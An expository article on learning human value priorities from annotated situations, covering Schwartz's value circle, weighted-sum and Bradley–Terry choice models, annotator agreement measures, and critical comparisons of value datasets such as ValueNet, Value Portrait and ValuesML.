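# Learning value priorities from annotated situations, and how the annotations record disagreement

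## Values, value priorities and value annotations

A value annotation is a person's record of which human values are at stake in a briefly described situation. An annotator might read "telling a friend that her first novel is dull" and mark it as honest, unkind and irrelevant to tradition. Researchers train language models on thousands of these annotations so that the models can identify the values at stake in situations nobody has annotated. The larger aim is to build an artificial agent that, when deciding what to say or do, weighs those values roughly as the people it acts for would.

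Such a decision involves two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. The first is about situations, such as whether the blunt verdict on the novel serves honesty. The second is about people, such as how much honesty matters to a particular person when it would hurt a friend's feelings. A model can identify every value in the situation and still have no information about which of them its user would give up.

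Annotators need a list of values to work from, and psychology supplies the one that matters most here.

### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out his theory of basic human values, which he defined as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Values differ from attitudes because they apply across situations. For example, wanting to be safe is a value, while disliking a particular dark street is an attitude.

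In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three things that all people have to cope with: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of their groups. For example, groups fall apart unless their members hold back impulses that would hurt others, so people value conformity. The table lists the ten values and the narrower ones into which Schwartz and his colleagues later divided them.

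| Higher-order group | Value | Its goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Shared by openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
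| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Not divided |
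| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and one act can often serve both. For example, a person who pursues success tends to gain authority as well. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Chasing novelty undermines old customs, and chasing one's own success gets in the way of helping people who need it. Two broad oppositions summarise these conflicts: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022)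 adds that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times. They can't separate the values this way within a single decision, which is why the order of priority matters.

Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of the circle into ten values was arbitrary, and he has compared the values to colours that shade into one another. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides six of the ten values and adds two new ones, for a total of nineteen. The new values are face, which means protecting one's public image and lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence. The finer division can change a finding. In a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm,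 but concern for personal security did not, a difference that a single security score would have hidden.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the circle of nineteen values on questionnaires from 53,472 people. They mapped the answers so that related values lay close together, and in the pooled data the values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. All 49 groups closely matched the pooled map on one of its two axes, but only 40 did on the other. The three questions on humility were acceptably consistent with one another in only 4 groups, and in about half of the groups people did not clearly separate achievement from the two kinds of power. The broad oppositions between values therefore look solid, but the finer distinctions look less so.

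If values blend into each other, two careful annotators can label the same act differently without either being wrong. For example, one might label obeying a curfew as security and the other as conformity.

### What a label can record

Given a situation and a value *v*, an annotator could answer any of these:

- **Relevance:** does the situation involve *v* at all?
- **Direction:** does it serve *v* or thwart it?
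- **Weight:** how much does *v* matter, to some particular person, against another value *w*?

Most value datasets record only relevance and direction. *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), for example, codes the answers "yes", "no" and "unrelated" as +1, −1 and 0, which leaves open whether a +1 on benevolence makes up for a −1 on achievement. Choosing between two options requires weights for how much each value matters when the values favour different options, but not when one option is at least as good as the other on every value and better on at least one.

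*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines these ideas formally. A *grounding* is a set of functions, one per value, that score how far each option serves that value. A *value system* is an agent's overall ordering of the options, built from the grounding by giving some values more weight than others. These weights are the agent's *priority profile*.

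There is some evidence that groups can give a value similar priority but ground it in different behaviours. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value was important. The typical behaviours differed between countries, although earlier surveys had found that people in different countries rank the values similarly. The paper also cites work on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. A priority profile that only gave "equality" a high weight would miss that difference.

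In a follow-up with 677 people, however, Hanel and colleagues found that participants could match behaviours to the right values even when only people in another country had come up with those behaviours. So people in different countries differ more in which examples come to mind than in which ones they accept. This suggests, though the study did not test it, that annotators will agree more when they answer yes or no for a named value than when they have to think of the values themselves.

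### From labels to a choice

The standard way to combine grounding and priority is a weighted sum. For an action *a*,

score(*a*) = *w*₁ × *g*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *g*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₘ × *g*ₘ(*a*)

where *g*₁(*a*) is the grounding of the action on value 1, *w*₁ is the weight of value 1, and so on through all *m* values. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A value that the action does not touch has a grounding of 0 and drops out.

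Take the friend with the dull novel. Action A is to tell her the truth, which scores +1 on honesty and −1 on kindness. Action B is to praise the book, which scores −1 on honesty and +1 on kindness. For someone who gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3:

- score(A) = 0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4
- score(B) = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4

This person tells the truth. Swapping the weights also swaps the scores, so a person who puts kindness first praises the book. The value labels are the same in both cases, so no number of extra labels of this kind would show which of the two a given user is.

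People can also disagree when their weights are identical. Suppose a second person has the same weights, 0.7 and 0.3, but thinks that kindness to a writer means honest criticism. For her, action A scores +1 on both values, for a total of 1.0. Someone who saw only her choices could mistake her for a person who cares about little except honesty.

The example also shows how much the annotations depend on the list of values. Schwartz's scheme places both honesty and kindness under benevolence, which is measured with items on being honest and on being helpful. An annotator asked whether telling the truth about the novel serves benevolence must privately settle the conflict between honesty and kindness before answering. Some will say yes and some no, so the data will record a trade-off between two values as a disagreement about one.

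People are not perfectly consistent, so modellers usually turn the scores into probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model does this with the formula

P(A over B) = exp(score(A)) / [exp(score(A)) + exp(score(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. With scores of 0.4 and −0.4 this gives 1.492 / (1.492 + 0.670), or about 0.69. The honesty-first person should tell the truth roughly seven times in ten. Equal scores give 0.5, and only the difference between the scores matters. Researchers mostly run the formula in the other direction: they observe which options people choose and look for the weights that make those choices most probable.

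The probabilities depend on the scale. If groundings run from −1 to +1 and the weights sum to 1, two scores can differ by at most 2, and the probability cannot exceed 0.88. To represent someone who would never tell the lie, a modeller has to widen the scale.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose the weighted sum because it is simple and easy to interpret. It assumes that a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another, so it cannot represent a limit that a person will not cross whatever the gain. It also assumes that the weights stay the same from one situation to the next.

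### Measuring agreement

So far we have taken the labels as given, but annotators disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, which is the percentage of pairs of annotators judging the same item who gave it the same label. Suppose three annotators judge whether each situation in two sets of four serves or thwarts a value.

| Situation | Set 1: serves / thwarts | Set 2: serves / thwarts |
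|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 4 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 1 |

Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree when the annotators are unanimous, and only one pair agrees when they split two to one. In both sets, 8 of the 12 pairs agree, or 67%.

But in set 2 nearly every mark is "serves", and annotators who used that label most of the time without reading would often match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

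κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, which is 0.667 in both sets. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all the marks and adding the squares. In set 1 each label has half of the marks, so Pₑ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and kappa is 0.33. In set 2 "serves" has ten of the twelve marks, so Pₑ is 0.694 + 0.028 = 0.722 and kappa is −0.20, slightly worse than chance. This difference matters for value data because most situations have nothing to do with most values, and many easy "unrelated" labels can make the percentage agreement look good.

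Kappa gives every mismatch the same weight, so a mix-up between security and conformity counts as much as one between security and stimulation, even though security and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

Priorities need a different measure, because they are orderings. Spearman rank correlation compares two rankings of the same *n* items. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

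where *d* is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. Say Ana ranks five values in the order benevolence, self-direction, security, achievement, tradition. Ben has the same order except that he swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four values have each moved one place, the squares add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed ones give −1.

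A high rank correlation between two people's value priorities does not guarantee that they agree about what to do. For example, one person might give three values weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another ranks them in the same order but with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. An action that serves the top value and thwarts the other two scores 0.2 for the first person and −0.2 for the second, so they disagree about whether to do it even though their rankings correlate perfectly.

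### What the evidence has to settle

Whether an agent can use any of this depends on three empirical questions.

Annotators may disagree because some were careless or because they understand a value differently. Better instructions and more annotators are the remedy for carelessness, but when people understand a value differently, a majority vote discards information about that difference.

Schwartz's definition gives some reason to hope that learned values will transfer to new situations, since a value is supposed to apply across situations. But he also holds that a value influences action only when the context makes it relevant and the person considers it important, so the weights someone reveals among friends may not predict what she does at work.

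A single priority profile can fail to represent a group whose members disagree. Suppose that five members weigh honesty and kindness at 0.7 and 0.3, and the other five weigh them the other way round. The average profile is 0.5 and 0.5, under which telling the truth about the novel and praising it tie at zero, although nobody in the group is indifferent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well profiles represent a group by their representativeness, which is the average share of a person's choices that the profile assigned to that person reproduces. On this one choice, the average profile scores 0, and either of the two real profiles scores 0.5 if it is assigned to everyone. Using both profiles, each assigned to the half of the group that holds it, scores 1.

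## How value datasets are built from situations

Qiu and colleagues built ValueNet to help chatbots take account of what their users value. It contains 21,374 short descriptions of everyday situations, each labelled for one of Schwartz's ten values. They found situations that involve values, had people judge them, and combined several people's judgements into one label. Other teams have done these steps differently, and their choices affect what a model can learn from the labels.

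### Finding the situations

The situations in ValueNet come from Social Chemistry 101, a corpus that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020 for studying everyday social norms. Its basic units are rules of thumb, short statements about how people ought to behave. The scenarios that Qiu and colleagues took from the corpus average about twelve words. One is "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed".

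To find scenarios relevant to a value, they searched the corpus for keywords from three sources:

- words in Schwartz's own definition of the value, such as "ambitious" and "successful" for achievement
- words with similar meanings or strong associations, which they looked up with a word-finding service called Datamuse
- words close to the original keywords in GloVe, a model that places words near each other if they tend to appear in similar contexts

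People checked the resulting lists. The search matched the stems of words, so "helping" and "helped" counted as the same keyword.

Keyword search can miss relevant scenarios because people often don't name the values at stake. "Telling my sister her haircut looks awful" sets honesty against kindness but contains neither word. The search can also return false matches. "Making an honest mistake at work" contains "honest", a keyword for benevolence, but has little to do with honesty. Workers can correct a false match by answering "unrelated", but they never see the scenarios that the search misses.

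The finished dataset also covers some values much more than others. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared several value datasets in *Value Portrait* and found that ValueNet has nearly ten times as many items on benevolence as on conformity. That ratio reflects the corpus, the keywords and the later filtering, so it does not indicate how often each value comes up in people's lives.

Because the search went value by value, each ValueNet item pairs a scenario with a single value. A label might record that an act serves benevolence without recording whether it also thwarts achievement. The weighted sum in the previous section requires a grounding for every value that an option affects, so a model trained on the labels has to supply the missing ones.

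### Asking the workers

Qiu and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The screen showed the definition of the value throughout, along with three examples whose correct answers were "yes", "no" and "unrelated". Workers had to get a practice question right before starting. They then answered ten questions, two of which were hidden checks.

Two PhD students created the checks by labelling some of the scenarios themselves and keeping 100 on which they agreed. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 (65%) passed. Most of the rest were probably careless, since a scenario on which two students agree is likely to be fairly clear. But the test also excludes anyone who understands a value differently from the students. Any agreement among the remaining workers is therefore among people whom Qiu and colleagues had already selected for understanding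 the values similarly.

The workers judged how a scenario would affect a given value. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that people approve of behaviour that promotes a goal they value and disapprove of behaviour that hinders it. This reasoning conflates whether an act serves a value, such as benevolence, with whether the worker approves of the act. A worker who thinks a parent is being too soft on a child could answer "no" to benevolence because she disapproves, even if she can see that the parent means to be kind.

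Qiu and colleagues also use the scores to describe the speaker, so the parent who forces a daughter to sleep in her own bed is described as valuing power and conformity. The scores are estimates of which values an act serves, and a single act isn't enough to show which values a person puts first. The parent might, for example, be following a doctor's advice and hate doing it.

### From four answers to one label

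Four workers annotated each scenario. Their raw agreement was 64.9% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, which is well above chance but far from complete agreement. The two figures are consistent, since kappa would be 0.47 if workers had used the three possible answers equally often and so agreed a third of the time by chance.

Qiu and colleagues wanted ValueNet to contain only commonly agreed attitudes, so they kept a scenario only if at least three of its four workers gave the same answer. They don't report how many scenarios this removed.

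A simple calculation shows how well such a rule can screen out disputed scenarios. Suppose that a share *p* of all the workers who might see a scenario would answer "yes", and the rest would answer "no". The scenario fails the test only if its four workers split two against two. There are six ways to pick which two say "yes", and each has probability *p*² × (1 − *p*)², so

P(kept) = 1 − 6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

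| How workers in general would split | Chance that the scenario is kept | Share of kept scenarios with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 62.5% | No majority exists |
| 60–40 | 65.4% | 27% |
| 70–30 | 73.5% | 11% |
| 80–20 | 84.6% | 3% |
| 90–10 | 95.1% | 0.4% |

A scenario that divides people exactly in half has a 62.5% chance of staying in the dataset. If it stays, whether it is labeled "yes" or "no" depends on which four workers happened to see it, and the dataset doesn't distinguish it from a scenario on which everyone agrees. When people split 60–40, more than a quarter of the scenarios that stay are labeled with the minority's answer.

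The rule filters out more disputed scenarios when answers are spread across all three options. If workers in general would split evenly between "yes", "no" and "unrelated", only a third of such scenarios pass. The rule is least effective when workers are divided between two answers, which is the pattern to expect when two groups of people understand a value differently.

A stricter rule requiring all four workers to agree would keep only 12.5% of the evenly divided scenarios, but it would also discard 34% of those with a 90–10 split. With four workers per scenario, it is hard to remove the disputed scenarios without also losing many of the clear ones. The alternative is to publish all four answers, as some later datasets do.

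Qiu and colleagues also released an "augmented" version of ValueNet, in which they relabelled scenarios with less agreement as "unrelated" to get more neutral examples. If two workers thought that reporting a friend to the police served benevolence and two thought that it thwarted benevolence, the augmented version would label the scenario "unrelated" even though all four agreed that benevolence was at stake.

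### Labelling arguments instead of actions

Arguments, as well as actions, have been labelled with values. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) did this in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) extended that collection from 5,270 arguments to 9,324 in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a note of whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. For example, one argument opposes ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Its labels are societal security and concern for all people, which Schwartz places under universalism.

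The researchers took most of their arguments from a collection in which crowd workers had written for and against 71 controversial topics, sampling the ones that other workers had rated as good. They didn't search for value keywords, which avoids ValueNet's keyword problem, but the choice of topics still affects how often each value appears. In a small test set of arguments from *New York Times* editorials about the coronavirus pandemic, 27.5% involved good health as a value, about twice the rate in the main collection.

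Three workers judged each argument, each answering a yes/no question about each of 54 values. They had to answer "yes" if someone could give the value as a justification for the argument, even if they disagreed. That instruction separates recognising a value from approving of it, which the ValueNet procedure doesn't clearly do. Because the workers judged every argument on every value, the dataset also shows which values occur together. At least two values occur in 94% of the arguments.

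The list of 54 values also helps with a problem from the previous section, where an annotator had to decide whether telling a friend the truth about her novel served benevolence. "Be honest" and "be loving" are separate questions, so the annotator can say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. However, the public competition for which the researchers made the dataset used 20 broader categories, and both values fall into the same one.

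The 4,780 new arguments required 774,360 answers. The work was open only to the 27 people who had passed the selection for the earlier dataset, and 13 of them returned, so each gave nearly 60,000 answers on average. ValueNet used 443 annotators, who each made far fewer judgements. If one of the 13 had an unusual idea of what counts as "being just", that idea could affect hundreds of labels.

The researchers merged the three answers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, and gives more reliable workers more influence. This works well against people who click at random. But it assumes that each question has one right answer, so a worker who consistently understands a value differently from the others may look unreliable. When MACE assigned about equal confidence to "yes" and "no", the researchers inspected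 the argument themselves and changed the label if they thought it necessary. As with ValueNet, the final label doesn't show whether the workers disagreed.

### Letting a language model name the values

Human annotation is slow, but a language model can list the values in a situation in seconds. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used one to build ValuePrism, the dataset presented in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024). People wrote the situations, the model named the values, rights and duties that bear on each one, and people checked its output.

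A model that generates value labels freely isn't limited to Schwartz's list. For the blunt verdict on the friend's novel, it could produce "honesty", "kindness" and "respect for creative effort", where ValueNet would only mark benevolence. A person checking the list can easily reject a value that makes no sense, but is less likely to notice that one is missing.

Cross-country work by Hanel and colleagues suggests that people accept more examples of a value than they would come up with on their own. People from many backgrounds might therefore approve a list of values that a model drew mostly from one culture, even though they would have written different lists. High approval would then show that the listed values are plausible, but not that the list is complete.

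### Starting from the readers' own values

Han and colleagues object to both human and machine labels because they may reflect stereotypes. Someone who labels a text as "benevolent", for example, reports what benevolence looks like to her. For their own dataset, Value Portrait, they look at who agrees with a text instead of having anyone label the values it involves.

The dataset began with 104 questions that people had asked, drawn equally from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the newspaper advice column *Dear Abby*. The language model GPT-4o then wrote five different replies to each question, making 520 question-reply pairs. On average, 46 people rated each pair on a six-point scale, answering "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?"

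The participants, who by coincidence also numbered 681, then filled in a 21-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values. For each pair and each value, Han and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the participants' ratings and their scores on the value. A reply counts as a measure of conformity, for instance, if people who care more about conformity tend to rate it as closer to their own thoughts. They kept the 549 correlations that were stronger than 0.3 in either direction and statistically significant at the 5% level.

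Some results make obvious sense. A student asked what to do about a friend on drugs, and one reply suggested bringing in a trusted adult. Agreement with that reply correlated positively with conformity (0.53) and negatively with self-direction (−0.36), two values from opposed groups on Schwartz's circle. Other results are odd. One reply to "What is love?" describes love as emotional connection, shared experience and dedication. People who scored high on benevolence were less likely to agree with it (−0.31), and people who scored high on power were more likely to (0.33), even though most annotators would surely label the reply as benevolence.

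Annotators' intuitions about love may be wrong, but chance is also a plausible explanation. With 520 pairs and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations to test. If no reply were related to any value, about 4% of the tests, or roughly 220, would still pass both thresholds with 46 raters. So as many as two-fifths of the 549 correlations could be due to chance, and Han and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests.

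They offer evidence that the correlations are meaningful. When a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, the values are on average 1.6 steps apart on the circle, compared with 3.5 steps when the directions are opposite. But people who score high on one value also tend to score high on its neighbours. A reply that correlates with benevolence by chance will therefore often correlate with universalism too, so this pattern would appear even if many of the correlations were due to chance.

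Han and colleagues also used their method to test ValueNet. They picked 20 of its items at random and asked 40 people per item whether they would do or say what it described. Only one item correlated with the value in its ValueNet tag. A 5% significance test would produce about one correlation in twenty by chance, so this result is not evidence that the tags identify who would do these things. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the tags they tested probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

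That conclusion goes too far, because the two datasets measure different things. ValueNet tries to record which value an act serves, which is its grounding. Value Portrait records which priorities people who agree with a text tend to have, and a text can only show this if people with different priorities respond to it differently. Helping a lost child plainly serves benevolence, but almost everyone would say they would do it, however much they care about benevolence compared with other values. Because their answers barely vary, they can't correlate with benevolence scores.

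Qiu and colleagues tried to remove scenarios on which people disagreed, whereas Han and colleagues looked for them. Han and colleagues used only Reddit posts on which fewer than 70% of readers had agreed, and told GPT-4o to write replies that would polarise people. They had first asked it to write each reply from the standpoint of a particular value, but only 9 of 80 of these replies correlated with the intended value. This is a reason for caution about synthetic value data, although it is harder to write like someone who holds a value than to recognise that value in a finished text.

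### Missing context, Western annotators and the list of values

The datasets differ in what they ask, of whom, and about what.

| Dataset | Unit and size | Who supplies the label | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 one-sentence scenarios | Four crowd workers per scenario | How does this affect the given value? |
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | Three crowd workers per argument | Could someone justify the argument with this value? |
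| ValuePrism | Human-written situations | A language model, with people checking | Which values, rights and duties bear on this? |
| Value Portrait | 520 pairs of a question and a reply | About 46 raters per pair, through their own value scores | How similar is this reply to your own thoughts? |

Short scenarios leave out facts that affect how people judge them. Forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed could be caring or harsh, depending on whether she is two or ten and whether she is frightened. The workers have to fill in these facts, and two workers who imagine different children may give different answers even if they understand benevolence in the same way. Their disagreement is then about the facts, though it looks like a disagreement about values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that one-sentence descriptions lack context, and say they used them because of the limits of current models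 and to keep the work manageable. The Reddit posts in Value Portrait give more context. In one, a parent spends a whole paragraph explaining the decision to make a seven-year-old stepson finish a level of a video game.

The annotators are also a narrow group. Qiu and colleagues describe ValueNet as a model of English-speaking cultures in North America. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues included arguments from a Chinese question-and-answer site and from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic religious texts, but all of their annotators had a Western background. The researchers warn that such annotators may misread the values implied in a text from another culture. A model that does well on these arguments has learned how Westerners read them. Han and colleagues recruited worldwide, but only in English, and they report limited ethnic diversity.

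Annotators using a fixed list can only label the values on it. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used categories that match Schwartz's nineteen values and added a twentieth, objectivity, which contains two values, being logical and having an objective view. Their annotators found each of these two values in more than one argument in ten. With Schwartz's list alone, they would have had to label those appeals as some other value or leave them out.

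## How much annotators agree, and how datasets record disagreement

Qiu and colleagues found moderate agreement among ValueNet's workers, but they had screened those workers with a test and later dropped the scenarios that split them most evenly. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement instead of filtering it out. They asked 1,079 Americans which of Schwartz's nineteen values they saw in ordinary social media posts, and two people looking at the same post often saw quite different values.

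### Nineteen values in ordinary posts

To get realistic posts, Epstein and colleagues recruited 281 American users of X and had them install a browser extension that downloaded posts from their feeds. They kept public posts in English and used GPT-4o to remove those that were unsafe to show or hard to understand. GPT-4o also roughly scored each remaining post on every value, so that the researchers could pick enough posts for the rarer values. They collected ratings of 5,211 posts, which probably express values more often than posts in a typical feed do.

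Each annotator rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. They rated each value from 0 to 6. To save time, annotators first judged broad groups of values, such as self-transcendence, and moved on to the narrower values in a group only if they had marked the group as present. One disagreement about a group could therefore lead to disagreements about several values.

The annotators first practised on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and they couldn't move on until they had ticked the right answers. They then rated four posts that, according to an earlier study, plainly did or did not express face (protecting one's public image) or self-direction in action. Anyone who got fewer than two of the four right had to stop. Someone who guessed between two answers for each post would pass 69% of the time, so the test can't have removed many people who understood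 a value in an unusual way.

To measure agreement on a post, Epstein and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between one annotator's nineteen ratings and another set of nineteen ratings. The correlation measures how similarly the two sets rank the values for that post. It doesn't measure which values the annotators themselves care about.

| One annotator's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
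|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another annotator | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other annotators | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| A model adapted to that annotator | 0.334 |

For the consensus training, the researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 with the most agreement, and trained GPT-4o to predict the average ratings. On new posts, the trained model agreed with individual annotators about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. Averaging removes the quirks and slips in each person's ratings, but a typical post had only five other annotators to average, while the model had learned from hundreds of posts. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model understands values better than people do.

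Even the highest correlation in the table is low, but Epstein and colleagues call the measure "extremely *conservative*" for this kind of data, because most ratings are 0. Suppose one annotator gives a 1 to caring, another gives a 1 to dependability, and both give 0 to everything else. They agree on seventeen of the nineteen values, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise readers to compare the correlations with one another rather than treat any as an absolute measure of quality. Still, agreement on zeros deserves little credit, because zeros are easy to agree on, like the many "unrelated" labels that inflate percentage agreement.

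The same problem affects the comparison between values. On the 0–6 scale, an annotator's rating was on average 1.11 points away from the mean of the other annotators' ratings. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.62 points each, and smallest for personal security, at 0.41. Epstein and colleagues list personal security among the values people agreed on most, but annotators hardly ever saw it. Its average rating was only 0.63 even in the posts that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing it. When nearly everyone answers 0, the gaps will be small even if people have different ideas of what personal security means.

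### A model adapted to each reader

The best result in the table comes from a model that predicts how a particular person will rate a post. Such a model needs information about that person, so every annotator also answered 25 calibration questions. Each question asks how far a post reflects one value. For example, two questions use the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays", one about novelty and the other about pleasure.

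Epstein and colleagues wanted questions that people would answer differently, and whose answers would say something about how they read other posts. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all nineteen values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They then chose the questions in three steps:

1. They subtracted the average rating for each combination, leaving only how far each person was above or below the average.
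2. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds patterns of deviations that go together. For example, people who see more caring than average in one post might also tend to see more tradition in another. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation.
3. For each of the 25 patterns, they picked the combination of post and value with the strongest link to it.

Describing the variation in ratings took many patterns, which suggests that annotators disagree in many different ways. One pattern would have been enough if they differed only in how readily they gave high ratings. However, random mistakes would also spread the variation over many patterns.

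The personal model consists of nineteen random forests, one per value, each of which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each forest predicts the person's rating for its value from the consensus-trained model's predictions for the post and the person's 25 answers. In nearly all the forests, the most useful input was the consensus prediction for the same value, so the personal model mostly starts from what people in general would say and adjusts it.

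Epstein and colleagues stress that people agree with this model 66% more than they agree with one another (0.334 against 0.201). Most of that improvement comes from the consensus training, which alone reaches 0.294. Personalisation accounts for at most the remaining 0.04. Some of that gain could come from extra data instead, because the forests were trained on individual ratings of about 3,000 posts and the consensus-trained model on only 600. A forest trained without the calibration answers would separate the two effects, but Epstein and colleagues don't report one.

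The study also tested the model on new posts rated by annotators whose other ratings were in the training data. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale are nearly enough to identify a person, so the model may have learned the habits of particular annotators. The study therefore doesn't show how well the model would work for a new user, who would answer the 25 questions but have no ratings in the training data.

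The researchers based the questions on whatever divided people most in the small study, so several values, including humility, have no question. Yet the personal predictions differ most from the consensus ones on humility. People's answers about other values may reveal how they think about humility, or the forests may correct the humility ratings in much the same way for everyone.

### Whether experts agree more

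Annotators might disagree because they lack training, in which case specialists should agree more. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) had 66 values researchers label 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The annotators highlighted each passage that expressed a value, chose one or more of the nineteen values, and noted whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained.

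They had much more training than four practice posts. They studied a detailed guide, worked through flashcards at four levels of difficulty, and all annotated the same political speech, then compared their annotations. During the year of annotation, the leaders of the language teams met every week to settle hard cases and added their decisions to the guide.

Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha was 0.486 for the nineteen values and 0.546 when they merged these into Schwartz's original ten. Both figures are below 0.667, a common threshold for reliable labels. Merging the values raised agreement only slightly, so most of the disagreement was between the ten broader values rather than over finer distinctions such as personal versus societal security. For example, one passage promised more qualified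 school bus drivers "to get kids to school" safely. One expert labelled it as concern for all people and the other as the security of society.

The alpha of 0.486 from Scharfbillig and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 0.201 from *Whose Values?*, because it leaves out some disagreements. They calculated it only for passages that both experts had highlighted, with at least half of the words in common, so it excludes cases where one expert saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none. *Whose Values?*, the social media study, counts such cases in full.

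Scharfbillig and colleagues cite better evidence on expertise from Milkova and colleagues (2023), who found that experts typically score only about 0.10 or 0.11 higher on alpha than non-experts. In the nine-language project, alpha stayed fairly stable within each language team throughout the campaign, so months of meetings and new rules did little to raise it. The initial training may have had its effect before anyone measured agreement.

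Levels of agreement differed far more among the language teams than between experts and non-experts. Alpha for the nineteen values ranged from 0.340 in the German team to 0.680 in the Greek team, although all the teams used the same guide. Differences in the texts may explain some of this variation, as may habits that a small team develops together. Team size alone doesn't explain it, since the Dutch team had only four annotators and an alpha of 0.380.

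Training can also raise agreement without making labels more accurate. Under the guide, annotators were supposed to look for the dominant value in an ambiguous passage and to prefer what the text states over what it implies. Two experts who follow these rules will agree more often, even if both can see a second value that ordinary readers would find just as important. Such labels help a researcher compare manifestos consistently, but they are less suitable for an agent that has to predict what its user will see in a message.

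### Why annotators disagree

One post in *Whose Values?* is about a professional football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator saw dependability and caring in it, and explained that it's important to thank the people who inspire us. Another saw achievement, because to her the story was about the player's success. Both had clearly read the post, and both answers make sense.

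Other disagreements have less legitimate causes, and each cause needs a different remedy. The table lists four of these causes, with a design that could detect each one.

| Cause | What goes on | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator misreads the text or clicks the wrong box | Ask the same person again and see whether the answer changes |
| Vague text | Annotators fill in missing facts differently | Add the facts and see whether the answers converge |
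| Different readings of a value | Annotators agree on the facts but not on what counts as, say, humility | Collect many labels per person and look for someone who departs from the others in a consistent direction |
| Different priorities | Annotators notice the values they care about, or let approval affect the label | Measure each annotator's own values separately and see whether they predict the labels |

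Adding more annotators per item isn't enough to separate careless people from people with a different view. In one hypothetical group, everyone agrees that a post expresses security, but each person clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. In another, nobody misclicks, but 10% of people sincerely think the post doesn't express security. In either group, three annotators have a 27% chance of splitting (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), and about a hundred out of a thousand annotators will dissent.

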